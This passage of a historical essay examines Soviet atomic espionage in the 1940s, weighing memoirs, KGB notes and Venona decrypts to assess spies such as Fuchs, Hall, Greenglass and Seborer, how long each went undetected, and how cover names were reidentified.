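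The government also checked on progress. Early in February 1943 its secretariat sent Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's deputy on the committee, a list of the tasks and what had become of them, which survives as Council of People's Commissars (1943), *About the Implementing of Decree No. 2352 cc*:

| Task | Deadline | Position in early February 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a nuclear laboratory | None given | Done, in Kazan, under Kurchatov |
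| Build a thermal diffusion plant to separate uranium-235 | 1 January | Designed but not built |
| Make enough uranium-235 for experiments | 1 March | Would be late |
| Study the fission of uranium-235 | 1 April | Waiting for the uranium-235 |
| Deliver the design of a laboratory centrifuge | 20 October | Delivered in mid-December |
| Build the centrifuge | 1 January | Not before March |
| Supply metals and two lathes | 1 November | Not supplied, because the Academy had not sent in its request |

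The Soviet Union was fighting at Stalingrad for most of these months, so any uranium work is evidence that its leaders were interested. But the project was small. It was held up because it lacked two lathes, at a time when American scientists had already run a reactor.

On 11 February 1943 the committee issued a second decree on the laboratory, number 2872. (The English translation of the editors' note mistakenly gives the first decree's number.) The laboratory moved to Moscow and became known as Laboratory No. 2. That May the committee gave it the unfinished building of a medical institute (State Defense Committee, *Order of the USSR GKO No. 3427 C*, 1943).

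The papers also show how Soviet scientists used the stolen information. According to Zhang, Kurchatov wrote his first assessment of the intelligence on 27 November 1942, the day before the Centre's urgent order to London, and concluded that the Soviet Union was behind Britain and America in every part of uranium research. In the spring of 1943 the KGB collected more on plutonium at his request. In a 14-page memorandum released in October 2025, he explained that foreign scientists preferred to separate isotopes by diffusion through a membrane. Soviet physicists had thought this practically useless for heavy elements and had concentrated on centrifuges. The passage TASS quotes appears to come from his assessment of 7 March 1943, which historians were already quoting in the 1990s, so it may not be new. It is still better evidence of the spies' influence than anything the spies wrote later, because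 Kurchatov was admitting that his own side had chosen the wrong method.

The Soviet atomic project expanded after Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin signed an order creating a nine-member Special Committee under Beria. State Defense Committee (1945), *Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op*, includes no budget figure, apparently because it let the committee decide how much money, labour and material the new atomic directorate needed. The state planning agency would enter the costs under "special expenditures". The directorate did not have to register its staff with the financial authorities, and outsiders could not ask about its work without special permission. Boris Vannikov gave up his post as munitions commissar to run it. In 1946 the government approved 30 million roubles for the first group of buildings at the new weapons laboratory alone.

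Point 13 of the order required Beria to organise foreign intelligence on uranium and atomic bombs and to oversee the atomic work of both the KGB and the GRU. The heads of the two services received only that point of the order. Fitin had complained to Merkulov that the services were pursuing the same scientists, and the remedy at the end of the war was to give them a common supervisor.

These officials wrote without knowing how events would turn out, which makes their papers more trustworthy than later accounts. The progress report is especially convincing because it doesn't make anyone look heroic. The September 1942 order is reliable evidence of what the committee demanded, but the published series is only a selection of documents, so it cannot show that no earlier order existed.

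### Sudoplatov and the four physicists

Pavel Sudoplatov, a senior KGB officer close to Beria, spent fifteen years in prison after Beria's fall in 1953. In 1994 he published *Special Tasks*, written with his son Anatoli and the American journalists Jerrold and Leona Schecter. The book claims that the most important information for the first Soviet bomb came from Oppenheimer, Fermi and the physicist Leo Szilard, with encouragement from Bohr. According to a passage quoted by the Nuclear Museum, they passed on secrets in conversation and in documents, "with their full knowledge" of where these would go.

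Physics Today (1994) reported Sudoplatov's further claims that Oppenheimer, Fermi and Szilard had helped the KGB place "moles" as assistants in Tennessee, Los Alamos and Chicago, and that agents in America had supplied 289 classified publications by July 1943. In the version that the Los Angeles Times (1994) printed, Elizabeth Zarubina, the wife of a Soviet intelligence chief in Washington, had befriended Oppenheimer and persuaded him to share secrets with German anti-fascists. The historian Robert Conquest thought at first that the memoir showed Oppenheimer "on the edge of committing treason".

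Most reviewers were unconvinced. Thomas Powers, writing in The New York Review of Books, treated the atomic chapter as a test of whether readers could trust the whole book. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) counted six major American reviews that were sharply critical, and noted in its own critique that the charge about the moles consisted of two unsupported sentences. Even the Russian state news agency, quoted in The New York Review of Books, called the book a mixture of truth, half-truth and "open inventions". Goodwin's *Pseudo-History Redux* (1995) reported that the FBI had cleared all four men that year.

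Sudoplatov may also not have had direct knowledge of wartime atomic espionage. He claimed to have run it, but the Federation concluded that he had probably taken charge only in 1945. The wartime orders and reports in Vassiliev's notes come mainly from Fitin, Ovakimyan and Merkulov. The notes also count against the claim about Oppenheimer, because the KGB was still hoping to approach him in October 1945. New York had only KVANT to report on in May 1943, so the 289 publications can't have come through there. They could have come from the West Coast, where the record is much thinner.

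In Sudoplatov's defence, the Schecters told TIME that they had set out to present his story, not to corroborate it (*Did Oppenheimer Really Help Moscow?*, 1994). That fairly describes an oral history, but it is a poor defence of an accusation of treason. A better argument is that Sudoplatov had named Oppenheimer, Fermi and Bohr in a plea to the Communist Party in 1982, long before any American publisher was interested, so he did not invent the story to sell a book. But he was a disgraced officer asking for rehabilitation, and famous names would have helped his case in Moscow too. A letter defending him in The New York Review of Books accused Powers of not wanting to believe that Soviet intelligence had "manipulated and used" the four scientists. This is a much weaker claim than the one in the book, since people can be used without knowing it.

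The strongest document in Sudoplatov's favor is Merkulov's letter to Beria of 2 October 1944, which the Schecters published in a second book in 2002. Merkulov wrote that Oppenheimer had told the KGB in 1942 that the American work had begun, and had helped some KGB sources gain access to it. If Merkulov was right, Sudoplatov was not simply making things up. But in February 1944 Merkulov's own officers had sent him a report that described Oppenheimer as someone the KGB still hoped to approach. Merkulov may have been claiming success to a superior who had just demanded results. The letter is a reason to keep the question of Oppenheimer open, but it doesn't support the charges against Fermi, Szilard and Bohr.

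### The visit to Niels Bohr

One of Sudoplatov's stories can be tested against independent evidence. He wrote that the first Soviet reactor was finished in the spring of 1946 but would not start, so the KGB sent the physicist Yakov Terletskii to Copenhagen to see Bohr. Bohr looked at a drawing, pointed to a spot and said the trouble was there. Sudoplatov claimed that this help allowed the reactor to start that December.

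Terletskii wrote his own account, *The Copenhagen Operation of Soviet Intelligence* (Terletskii, 1994), in 1973 from brief notebook entries made at the time. The historians A. V. Andreev and A. B. Kozhevnikov compare the two versions in their introduction. The trip did take place, as Bohr's archive has the letters that arranged it, and his son, who was in the room, confirmed the meeting. But it was in November 1945, before there was a reactor to repair. The reactor building was not ready until June 1946, and assembly began that November.

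The meeting sounds rather awkward. Terletskii was not a nuclear specialist, did not know Bohr, needed an interpreter, and recited questions he had memorized. Andreev and Kozhevnikov think the meeting contributed very little to the Soviet project. Bohr had political reasons to receive a Soviet visitor, because he wanted the powers to share atomic information openly and control the weapon together. He probably did not know many technical details of the bomb.

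Terletskii belonged to a group of Moscow University physicists who had lost a long fight with the Academy, and he was harsh about Kurchatov. These grudges are a reason to discount his opinions of colleagues, but they have little bearing on the date of a journey. Andreev and Kozhevnikov advise believing Sudoplatov, on the whole, about the officers and agents he dealt with directly, and distrusting him on dates, science and results. This seems about right for other intelligence memoirs too. Old officers remember who went where, but they often never knew how valuable the information was, and they have a strong motive to believe it was very valuable.

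### PERSEUS

In April 1991 Vladimir Chikov, a KGB colonel who worked in public relations, described an American physicist with the cover name PERSEUS. Chikov said that PERSEUS offered his help in New York to Morris Cohen, an American who spied for the Soviet Union, before Cohen joined the army in mid-1942. According to Chikov, PERSEUS then went to Los Alamos, about eighteen months before Fuchs, and refused all payment. Cohen's wife, Lona, travelled to New Mexico to collect his secrets. Yatskov confirmed the story the next year, and *How Soviets Stole U.S. Atom Secrets* (Dobbs, 1992) reported the "unknown spy" on the front page of The Washington Post. Dobbs noticed contradictions in Chikov's account but thought the agent must exist unless the Russians were staging an enormous hoax. He argued that some of the papers released in 1992 could only have come from a scientist deep inside the project.

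Fuchs and Hall were both deep inside the project, so no other physicist is needed to explain those papers. The dates are also a problem, because the laboratory had not opened eighteen months before Fuchs reached Los Alamos in August 1944.

The KGB's own records are the strongest evidence against the existence of PERSEUS, supposedly a physicist recruited in 1942. Such an agent should appear in its February and November 1944 surveys of atomic agents, but neither mentions one. The cover name PERS has caused a lot of confusion because it looks like a shortened PERSEUS, but it was the later cover name of FOGEL, an engineer named McNutt.

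Much of the rest of the PERSEUS story fits Hall, a young physicist who volunteered and whose parents lived in New York. Lona Cohen did carry his material. Haynes and Klehr conclude that Chikov and the service made PERSEUS out of parts of Hall's story and added false details to mislead. Sudoplatov did not remember the name and suspected that Yatskov or his colleagues had invented it to hide real sources. Such an invention could have helped protect Hall, who was still alive and unknown to the public, although the FBI had known his name from the decrypts since about 1950. It could also have let the service impress Russians with a master spy whom the Americans had never caught. No document settles whether Chikov was lying or repeating a legend that others had prepared.

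Even so, Chikov and Yatskov were right that a second physicist had spied at Los Alamos. The public knew of only one in 1991, and the Venona releases confirmed the second four years later. Dismissing their story because it came from the KGB would have meant missing a real spy, although the story pointed to the wrong man.

In a 1999 memoir, Jeremy Stone, the president of the Federation of American Scientists, described a "Scientist X" whom he suspected of being PERSEUS. Readers soon recognised the physicist Philip Morrison. Morrison replied that PERSEUS was supposed to have fought in Spain, whereas he had been a student at Berkeley during that war and had walked with a cane since having polio as a child. His parents had also not lived in New York, as those of PERSEUS reportedly had. Stone accepted the denial.

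## Confessions, investigations and spies found outside the cables

In April 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy published *Soviet Atomic Espionage*, which named three proven spies with access to the atomic project: Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass and Allan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in Canada. It added Bruno Pontecorvo, another physicist who had worked there, because he had disappeared behind the Iron Curtain the previous September and Soviet officials could now question him freely. The committee estimated that the four had saved the Soviet Union at least eighteen months. But it had no evidence that Pontecorvo had passed on anything before he fled, and the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb by then.

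The list came from three confessions, a defector's papers and a disappearance. It left out Theodore Hall, whom the FBI had identified from the decrypts but could not charge, and several people no Western government had yet found.

### From a decrypt to Fuchs

For several months in 1949 investigators had a description of Fuchs but no name. According to the FBI's summary of the case, Robert Lamphere showed British intelligence officers the material on an agent called REST that April, and they began trying to identify him. On 29 August the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb project, sent the FBI MSN-12, a report that the New York station had mentioned in a telegram of June 1944. The report gave its author as K. Fuchs, which settled who REST was.

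Fuchs's name was already in several files. Canadian police had found it in a notebook belonging to Israel Halperin, a mathematician later acquitted of spying, and it was also in a captured German list of Communists and Soviet agents. Fuchs also had a sister in Massachusetts whose husband had been a Communist.

None of this had led to an inquiry, partly because the FBI had no authority over the project and had agreed in April 1943 not to investigate anyone connected with the bomb unless military intelligence asked. The Army gave the FBI Fuchs's name in March 1944 and reported his move to Los Alamos that August, but never requested an investigation because the British had vouched for him. The British knew by 1941 that the Gestapo had called him a Communist, but had no way to check the claim.

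### What Fuchs dated and what he left out

Even after the FBI had Klaus Fuchs's name, there was no case against him to take to court. The National Archives' *Emil Julius Klaus FUCHS*, the catalogue entry for one of his MI5 files, notes that the investigation produced no evidence of espionage and that his conviction rested solely on his confession. He gave it to William Skardon, an MI5 interrogator, on 27 January 1950. In the extract published as The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said he last passed on information in February or March 1949. He thought the worst thing he had done was to give away the principle of the plutonium bomb. He said he later began withholding some information while at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory, but could not say exactly when.

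Fuchs confessed to spying from 1942. The GRU telegram from London dates his meeting with a Soviet officer to 8 August 1941, so his confession puts the start of the espionage at least several months late, and perhaps a year or more. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy repeated the error, writing that he first took up atomic research in 1942. Yet its own volume prints a letter from Karl Cohen, who had worked on uranium separation in New York and believed that Fuchs's name was on theoretical papers about the process as early as 1941. Fuchs may have misremembered, since he was describing events more than eight years old and his interrogators had no file of wartime meetings to remind him.

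Fuchs revealed even less about how many spies there were. Some of the people he had met were strangers to him. He knew others by sight, but told Skardon that he might never be able to do anything that would give them away. The committee thought that Fuchs, May and Pontecorvo probably did not know that the others were spies, although Pontecorvo knew May in Montreal and Fuchs at Harwell. Even a full confession could therefore reveal only a spy's own contacts if he had followed the secrecy rules.

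Congress did not publish Fuchs's full confession. One argument against publication was that he might have "overconfessed", claiming to have betrayed secrets he had actually kept, in the hope that newspapers would print them and Moscow would read them. The committee called this a remote possibility.

### Gold, Greenglass and a chain that nearly broke

Fuchs could describe his American courier but did not know his name. The FBI wanted to question Fuchs at once, but the British government objected that no foreign police force had ever interrogated a prisoner in a British jail. In March the FBI complained that the delay had seriously impaired its search for his American contacts. After weeks of diplomacy, Lamphere and a colleague interviewed Fuchs between 20 May and 2 June 1950, almost four months after his confession. He picked out photographs of Harry Gold. Gold confessed too, and his information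 led the FBI to Greenglass in June.

The KGB had foreseen that the investigation could reach David and Ruth Greenglass. In a letter of 10 April, recorded in Vassiliev's notes from Greenglass's file (Wilson Center translation), the Centre traced the links from Fuchs through Gold to the Greenglasses and Julius Rosenberg. It wanted the Greenglasses out of the country, but Ruth had just spent about ten weeks in hospital with severe burns and was about to give birth. On 25 May, after Gold's arrest, the Centre approved $10,000 for two families to escape through Mexico to Czechoslovakia. By 7 June people were watching the Greenglasses' building, and the FBI detained David about a week later. If Ruth had been well enough to travel in April, the FBI might never have heard David's account.

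The chain existed only because the KGB had used Gold as the courier for both Fuchs and Greenglass at Los Alamos. Hall had a different courier, so neither Gold nor Greenglass could lead the FBI to him.

KGB records support the first part of Greenglass's story. He testified that in November 1944 his wife, Ruth, told him he was working on an atomic bomb, which she had learned from Rosenberg. Vassiliev copied Rosenberg's report on recruiting Ruth, which describes how he and his wife, Ethel, asked her whether she would help the Soviet Union and then gave her questions to put to David. The file also lists what Greenglass supplied, including 33 pages on the bomb that the KGB rated "highly valuable" and a 22-page description of it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had ranked him the least effective of the four spies it assessed. In December 1948 the Centre also rated him low, because it thought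 he had too little education to be useful as an independent source.

The committee wrongly reported that Greenglass's spying had ended by 1946, when he left the Army. In 1948 the KGB was pressing him, through Rosenberg, to go back to Los Alamos, and that December a sample of uranium-238 from him was on its way to Moscow. He also recommended four former colleagues who were then in Chicago. The Centre gave all four cover names straight away, though nothing in the notes suggests that any of them helped the KGB or knew of its interest. In early 1950 Greenglass was working in a factory that made stabilisers for tank guns and offered to copy the blueprints.

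The record based on the confessions dated the start of Fuchs's spying too late and the end of Greenglass's too early, which makes the espionage look shorter than it was. One would expect such errors when investigators depend on people facing prison and lack documents that could contradict them.

### Why nobody charged Hall

The decrypts were stronger evidence against Hall than against Fuchs, because one telegram gave Hall's real name. But the Army would not allow the decrypts in court, so prosecutors needed a confession or a witness. Fuchs, Gold and Greenglass confessed, but Hall did not. His courier, Lona Cohen, vanished from New York with her husband in June 1950. Hall's friend Saville Sax could have testified against him, but Sax would have had to admit his own part.

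In a KGB paper of December 1953, an officer wrote that American counter-intelligence had questioned two agents in 1951, one of whom had supplied valuable atomic information, and that the KGB did not know why the Americans had taken an interest in them. The paper does not name the two, but Hall and Sax fit the description well. The officer did not know how the British had caught Fuchs either. He suggested that Lavrenty Beria, then under arrest in Moscow, might have betrayed them all. Kvasnikov replied that they had only speculation to use against Beria.

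This ignorance is surprising, since Kim Philby had been receiving Venona translations in Washington from 1949. Either Philby did not explain the Fuchs case in his reports or the KGB kept them from its scientific section, which in 1959 was still hoping to ask Fuchs what had gone wrong. Keeping the decrypts out of court therefore hid the source from some of the Soviet officers most concerned, but it also let Hall go free. Hall made a guarded admission in 1997, two years after the decrypts became public.

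### May, Norwood and Koval

Codebreakers had the most success with the New York KGB's telegrams, especially those from 1944, in which Fuchs, Greenglass and Hall all appear. May, Melita Norwood, George Koval and Oscar Seborer worked for the GRU, reported to another station or came under the KGB's control only in 1945, so investigators had to find them by other means.

May belonged to the GRU's network in Canada. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with papers that exposed May. None of the readable telegrams about the bomb comes from the GRU in Ottawa, so the decrypts alone would not have exposed him. May admitted that he had written a general report on atomic energy and handed over samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233, but he refused to identify a Soviet contact. He claimed that most of his information was about to be published. The Joint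 Committee on Atomic Energy pointed out that he had known a great deal that was still secret in 1951, so either he had left much of it out of his report or the claim was false. Gouzenko's papers are better evidence than May's account, but they cover only what passed through one embassy.

Norwood is almost certainly TINA, the secretary whom the Centre praised in a telegram to London, so she was in the cables, but under a cover name that did not identify her. MI5 suspected her by 1965 but never questioned her. Vasili Mitrokhin, a retired KGB archivist, confirmed the suspicion in 1992, when he brought his notes on the service's files to Britain. The public learned her name in 1999. Like Vassiliev's notebooks, Mitrokhin's notes are one man's copies of files that outsiders cannot see, but he made his secretly, without the KGB choosing what he could read.

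Koval, an American whom the GRU had trained in Moscow, reached Oak Ridge as an Army technician in 1944. The readable GRU telegrams from New York date from 1943, so they could not have mentioned his work at Oak Ridge. The FBI investigated him in the 1950s, after he had returned to the Soviet Union, and kept the matter quiet. He became widely known only in November 2007, when President Putin posthumously made him a Hero of the Russian Federation. The award is good evidence that he worked for the GRU, but Russian officials had good reason to exaggerate his achievements.

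### Oscar Seborer

Oscar Seborer's case best shows how two incomplete records can together identify someone whom neither could identify alone. Seborer was an Army technician at Oak Ridge and then at Los Alamos. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) first publicly named him as a spy.

The first record came from Jack Childs, an American Communist who secretly worked for the FBI. In Toronto in November 1954, he heard a Canadian party official ask a New York lawyer, Isidore Needleman, how to spell "Seborer". Over the next year, Needleman told Childs that Oscar had been in New Mexico and that he had been the go-between for Oscar, Oscar's brother Stuart and a Russian. He also wrote on paper, which he then burned, that Oscar had handed over "the formula" for the bomb. An FBI microphone in Needleman's office confirmed Childs's memory of one conversation. But Needleman was a lawyer,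 so his remark about a formula is poor evidence of what Oscar had supplied.

The second record is a 1947 KGB message that Vassiliev copied and the Venona codebreakers never read. It describes a group that included three brothers and, judging by the cover name, a woman. Someone at Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York, had organised the group. One brother, GODSEND, had been at Los Alamos and had supplied information on ENORMOZ. The Centre wanted to know whether he could go back.

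Needleman had been a lawyer for Amtorg. Oscar had brothers named Max and Stuart, and he applied for a civilian job at Los Alamos in May 1947 but withdrew a month later. The KGB message used only a cover name, which Childs did not know. Childs reported forty years before Vassiliev saw the file, and the relevant FBI papers became public only in 2011, so neither account could have shaped the other. The identification is about as strong as it can be without a confession.

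What Seborer gave away is much less certain. According to the KGB message, the group was created in 1945 and "had hardly been used for work". But Needleman reported in 1963 that the brothers, by then in Moscow, expected to be executed if they ever went home. Klehr and Haynes suggest that Oscar had worked for the GRU before the KGB took over the group. In 1944 the FBI had found notes on Oak Ridge experiments in the New York apartment of a GRU officer, Arthur Adams, which could equally have come from Seborer or Koval. Citing a post on a Russian blogging site, Klehr and Haynes report that the Soviet government gave Seborer the Order of the Red Star in 1964, which they take as a sign that he had done something important.

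In *Oscar Seborer*, Carr (2020) used the Los Alamos archives to work out what Seborer could have known. Seborer arrived on 21 December 1944 and joined a section that built electronics for the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators. He also helped with measurements for the Trinity test. He was not a member of the scientific staff, so laboratory policy limited him to the information his job required. Carr judges that what Seborer could see was about as valuable as what Greenglass could see, and rejects a New York Times report that Seborer probably knew more than the other three Los Alamos spies. Carr found no evidence of what Seborer stole. As an employee of the laboratory that failed to catch Seborer, Carr might be inclined to play down the damage, but he bases his argument on personnel records that give dates.

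Loyalty boards examined Seborer's Communist connections between 1949 and 1951, while he was working for the Navy, but found no sign of espionage. He left the country in July 1951. The FBI later showed photographs of the Seborers to Gold, the Greenglasses and Elizabeth Bentley, but nobody recognised them. The FBI then had to investigate discreetly, because an obvious inquiry would have revealed to Needleman that Childs was an informant. Childs and his brother Morris were the FBI's best sources on the American party's dealings with Moscow, and they kept reporting until 1980.

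The decrypts were unlikely to expose this group, because the KGB took it on only in 1945, and analysts could read very few of New York's telegrams from that year.

### How long discovery took

The table shows when each person began to help with atomic espionage, excluding earlier spying on other subjects. "First suspicion" means official suspicion of a crime connected with secret work, since the authorities knew about several people's Communist connections much earlier. Some dates are approximate, especially Koval's.

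| Person | Start | First suspicion | Identification | Public knowledge | What exposed them | Years from start to identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Early 1945 | September 1945 | September 1945 | Early 1946 | Gouzenko's papers | Under 1 |
| Greenglass | Late 1944 | January 1950, over missing uranium | June 1950 | June 1950 | Gold's confession | About 5½ |
| Hall | October 1944 | 1950 | 1950 | 1995 | Decrypted cables | About 5½ |
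| Fuchs | August 1941 | 1949 | September 1949 | February 1950 | Decrypted cables, then his confession | 8 |
| Seborer | 1945 or earlier | November 1954 | 1955 | 2019 | FBI informant | At least 10 |
| Koval | 1944 | 1950s | Mid-1950s | 2007 | FBI inquiries, then a Russian award | About 10 |
| Norwood | By 1945 | 1965 | 1992 | 1999 | Mitrokhin's notes | 47 |

The median delay from the start of spying to identification is eight years, which is Fuchs's delay. The doubtful dates would change this only if the FBI had identified Koval before about 1952. Eight years was long enough for the Soviet Union to steal the design, build a bomb and test it. Of these seven people, only May was identified before the first Soviet test.

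The public found out much later, a median of 51 years after the spying began, because the American government knew about Hall, Seborer and Koval for decades without announcing it. A historian in 1990 who had read every confession and trial transcript would still have known fewer than half of these names.

Eight years is also too low an estimate for atomic spies in general, because it leaves out those nobody has identified, whose delays are the longest and cannot yet be measured. The real names of the agents ERIC and FOGEL became public only in 2009, more than sixty years after they began spying. Adding them to the seven raises the median to about ten years.

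If six more people had instead spied on the project and never been found, the median delay for all thirteen would be the seventh-longest, Norwood's 47 years. With seven such spies, the median could not be calculated because half the group would still be undiscovered.

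## How many atomic sources there were and who is still unidentified

At least eleven people gave Soviet intelligence information on the atomic project, and nine of them passed on material from inside it. Counting everyone with a cover name, or everyone a KGB station claimed to be working with, gives a higher total, but stations had good reason to claim agents before those agents had produced anything.

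### The count

In the table below, a person counts as a source if there is good evidence that they gave information on uranium or the bomb to a Soviet officer, agent or courier between 1941 and 1949, even if they didn't know where it was going. Each person counts once, however many cover names the KGB used. The table leaves out couriers and handlers, such as Harry Gold and Julius Rosenberg, and people the KGB only hoped to recruit. It also leaves out Harold Urey's assistant, whose gossip reached the KGB in November 1941, and John Cairncross. In the KGB notes, Cairncross only checks that gossip, although other writers credit him with much more.

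| Person | Cover names | Service | Place | Knew it was for the Soviets? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | REST, CHARLES | GRU, then KGB | Birmingham, New York, Los Alamos, Harwell | Yes | Cables, KGB notes, confession |
| Theodore Hall | MLAD | KGB | Los Alamos | Yes | Cables, KGB notes, guarded admission |
| David Greenglass | BUMBLEBEE, KALIBR | KGB | Los Alamos | Yes | Cables, KGB notes, confession |
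| Oscar Seborer | GODSEND | KGB, perhaps GRU before | Oak Ridge, Los Alamos | Yes | KGB notes, FBI informant |
| George Koval | DELMAR | GRU | Oak Ridge | Yes | FBI inquiries, Russian award |
| Allan Nunn May | ALEK | GRU | Canada | Yes | Defector's papers, confession |
| Engelbert Broda | ERIC, QUID | KGB | Cambridge | Yes | KGB notes |
| Melita Norwood | TINA | KGB | Metals research association, London | Yes | Cables, KGB notes, Mitrokhin's notes |
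| Russell McNutt | FOGEL, PERS | KGB | Plant design | Not by November 1944, according to the KGB | Cables, KGB notes |
| Boris Podolsky | KVANT | KGB | Outside the project | Yes | Cables, KGB notes |
| Clarence Hiskey | RAMSAY | KGB | Columbia University | Probably not | KGB notes; in the cables only as a target |

The last two are marginal. Podolsky had no job on the project, and Hiskey revealed little more than the fact that he was working on a bomb. Without them the count is nine. Four of those nine worked at Los Alamos, the same number that Klehr and Haynes count there.

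The evidence for the nine sources varies in strength. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass all appear in both the cables and the KGB notes, and each made some admission. The evidence is weakest for Koval, because a Russian medal and an old FBI inquiry show that he worked for Soviet intelligence, but not what he gave it.

The evidence on Broda comes mainly from Vassiliev's notes, but two earlier books based on KGB archives give it some support. According to the Wilson Center index to the notes and cables, both describe an unnamed source called "K", who seems to be the same man. Broda's later cover name, QUID, is "Kvid" in Russian, which begins with K.

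Broda's cover name, ERIC, can also mislead. A source called ERIC appears in the New York cables in October 1944, but she was Leona Franey, the chief librarian at Bell Aircraft. The KGB was trying to recruit her and her husband, who were both already working with the FBI as double agents. Venona's analysts later decided that her cover name was ERICA.

### Identifications that changed

When a telegram did not give a real name, the Venona analysts and the FBI had to match a few details, such as a journey or an employer, to someone they already knew about. This works well when the details are many and unusual, but several atomic cover names appear in so few readable telegrams that the analysts had little evidence to use. Vassiliev's notes have since changed most of those identifications, and the index compiled from both sets of documents shows how.

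The KGB paid KVANT 300 dollars at a meeting on 14 June 1943. For decades the translators did not know where, because they had not recovered the city's cover name. Benson learned what happened next from Alec Hobart, a Venona veteran at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Hobart worked out that the city was CARTHAGE, meaning Washington. Someone whose name is redacted then noticed that Bruno Pontecorvo had been in the United States on that date, probably in Washington. The match looked convincing in 1979, but it depended on one date, one city and the suspicion that Pontecorvo's flight had already aroused. NSA's final translation, dated 10 October 1979, still lists KVANT as unidentified.

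The KGB file suggests that KVANT ("quantum") was Boris Podolsky, a Russian-American physicist known for a 1935 paper on quantum mechanics that he wrote with Albert Einstein and Nathan Rosen. According to the Wilson Center index, the notes record that Podolsky approached the Soviet embassy and offered to go to the Soviet Union to work on uranium-235. KVANT made the same offer. The identification is not quite certain, because the index matches the two by description and quotes no passage that equates the names. However, very few physicists can have made that offer at the embassy in 1943.

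Podolsky was working outside the project, so he was probably selling the KGB his own ideas, and the Nuclear Museum probably exaggerates in calling his information atomic bomb secrets. The museum, following Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev's *Spies*, also says he supplied complex equations on separating uranium by gaseous diffusion. The readable part of the telegram describes distillation, but the gaps could have covered diffusion as well.

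The firmest new identification is that of FOGEL, later code-named PERS, as Russell McNutt. Benson described FOGEL as an important agent whom nobody had identified. The biographical details in the KGB file leave little doubt that he was McNutt, and they suggest he was less important than Benson thought.

Benson knew that Lona Cohen had collected material from agents in New Mexico, and he expected to find her and her husband, Morris, in the traffic. He suggested that they were HURON and ERIE, whose cover name the KGB later changed to ERNEST. The Wilson Center index instead lists Morris as VOLUNTEER, whom the Venona analysts had not identified. Lona appears in a 1944 telegram only as VOLUNTEER's wife.

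HURON was Byron Darling, a physicist who worked on synthetic rubber. The notes name him directly, so this identification is also firm. The KGB valued Darling mainly because he knew the atomic scientist Enrico Fermi. In a report of late 1944, Semyon Semyonov, who had been the New York station's senior officer for scientific espionage, called Fermi the "connection of greatest interest". Darling was an agent and a possible route to Fermi, but there is no sign that he supplied atomic information himself. The index identifies ERNST as Paul Nahin. In March 1945, the New York station hoped to approach Oppenheimer through him.

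The notes seem to settle that **RAMSAY** was Clarence Hiskey, since many separate documents in them use it as his cover name. The Venona analysts had considered whether it was instead the real name of the physicist Norman Ramsey, only because the names sound alike, and Benson adopted that identification. RAMSAY's meetings with the wife of a Chicago party official should have raised doubts, because they would have been difficult for a senior scientist at Los Alamos.

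Benson thought that VEKSEL might be Oppenheimer. The argument for Fermi in the Wilson Center index begins with two messages. On 21 March 1945 the Centre ordered HURON to Chicago to find VEKSEL and a second person. NSA withheld the second person's name, Goldsmith, from the text but left it in the message's title. In April a New York officer reported that HURON had done nothing to renew his acquaintance with Fermi and had not written to Fermi or Goldsmith. Because the order links Goldsmith with VEKSEL and the reply links him with Fermi, VEKSEL in these messages is almost certainly Fermi.

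Fermi's cover name in the notes is VECTOR ("Vektor" in Russian). The index therefore suggests that the Americans reconstructed this part of the codebook slightly wrong and read the name as VEKSEL ("bill of exchange").

The telegram of 26 May 1945 is harder to explain. It names VEKSEL as director of the RESERVATION, apparently Los Alamos, but Fermi was never its director. The index proposes that New York had heard Fermi was there by then and assumed he was in charge because he was so famous. It adds that the KGB did not understand Oppenheimer's position until well into 1945. But Vassiliev's notes record the Centre telling New York on 21 December 1944 that Oppenheimer was in charge at the camp, which weakens this explanation. New York muddled much else, and could have forgotten or muddled this too. The identification of VEKSEL as Fermi is therefore strong for March but only probable for May.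 In either case VEKSEL was only a target, so he does not belong in the table.

The cover name **SOLIDNYJ** ("solid") appears beside KVANT in an August 1943 telegram, and Benson thought its owner was probably connected with atomic espionage. The index lists SOLID as an earlier cover name of James Hibben, chief of the chemical division of the US Tariff Commission. The FBI had information that Hibben was using his position to look at papers on military explosives that had nothing to do with his job. If SOLIDNYJ is the same SOLID, he was a source on something other than atomic research.

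Most of these changes replaced the original candidate with a less important person. Pontecorvo, Ramsey and Oppenheimer were well-known physicists, which made them tempting candidates when there were few clues. Anyone trying to identify the remaining sources faces the same temptation.

The index also contains mistakes. It identifies the British Professor Fowler in the first uranium telegram as Glenn Fowler, a Manhattan Project scientist. It is wise to check an entry against the document it cites, but this is harder than it should be because, as Coldspur found, the Venona translations are scattered over several websites, none of which seems to hold a complete set in usable order.

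### Who is still missing

BIR, one of the five atomic agents that the New York station claimed in March 1945, was Alfred Slack, according to the Wilson Center index. The KGB had called him EL until October 1944. Slack admitted that he had passed on industrial secrets in the late 1930s, when he worked at Eastman Kodak. But nothing in the KGB papers shows that he ever supplied atomic information, so identifying him does not add to the count of atomic sources.

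**An unknown visitor** left a secret document at the Soviet consulate in New York in the summer of 1944, and apparently nobody has named this person since. Saville Sax took Theodore Hall's report to the same building in October, too late to be this visitor. The visitor could still turn out to be someone in the table. If not, he or she had access to secret papers, volunteered to help and then disappeared from the record.

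**VOLOK** appears in the New York telegram of 21 September 1944, right after a gap of 45 groups. He was a Communist working in a plant on ENORMOZ, and he had learned "yesterday" that he was being dismissed because of his political past. The station must have been in close touch with him or someone who knew him to get the news within a day. The readable text does not show that he told the KGB anything about his work.

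The index lists VOLOK as unidentified, but the American government may know who VOLOK was. In his history, Benson added something in brackets directly after the cover name, but censors blacked it out in the released copy. The page carries the exemption code for personal privacy, so the redacted words were probably VOLOK's real name.

VOLOK is unlikely to be the only such case. Benson's *The Venona Story* explains that NSA withheld some names to protect people's privacy. The withheld names include those of a professor at the Radiation Laboratory whom the GRU hoped to approach in 1943 and several people in the San Francisco telegram of November 1945. NSA may not know who the man in that telegram who offered the uranium figure was, because his name falls in a gap in the decrypt.

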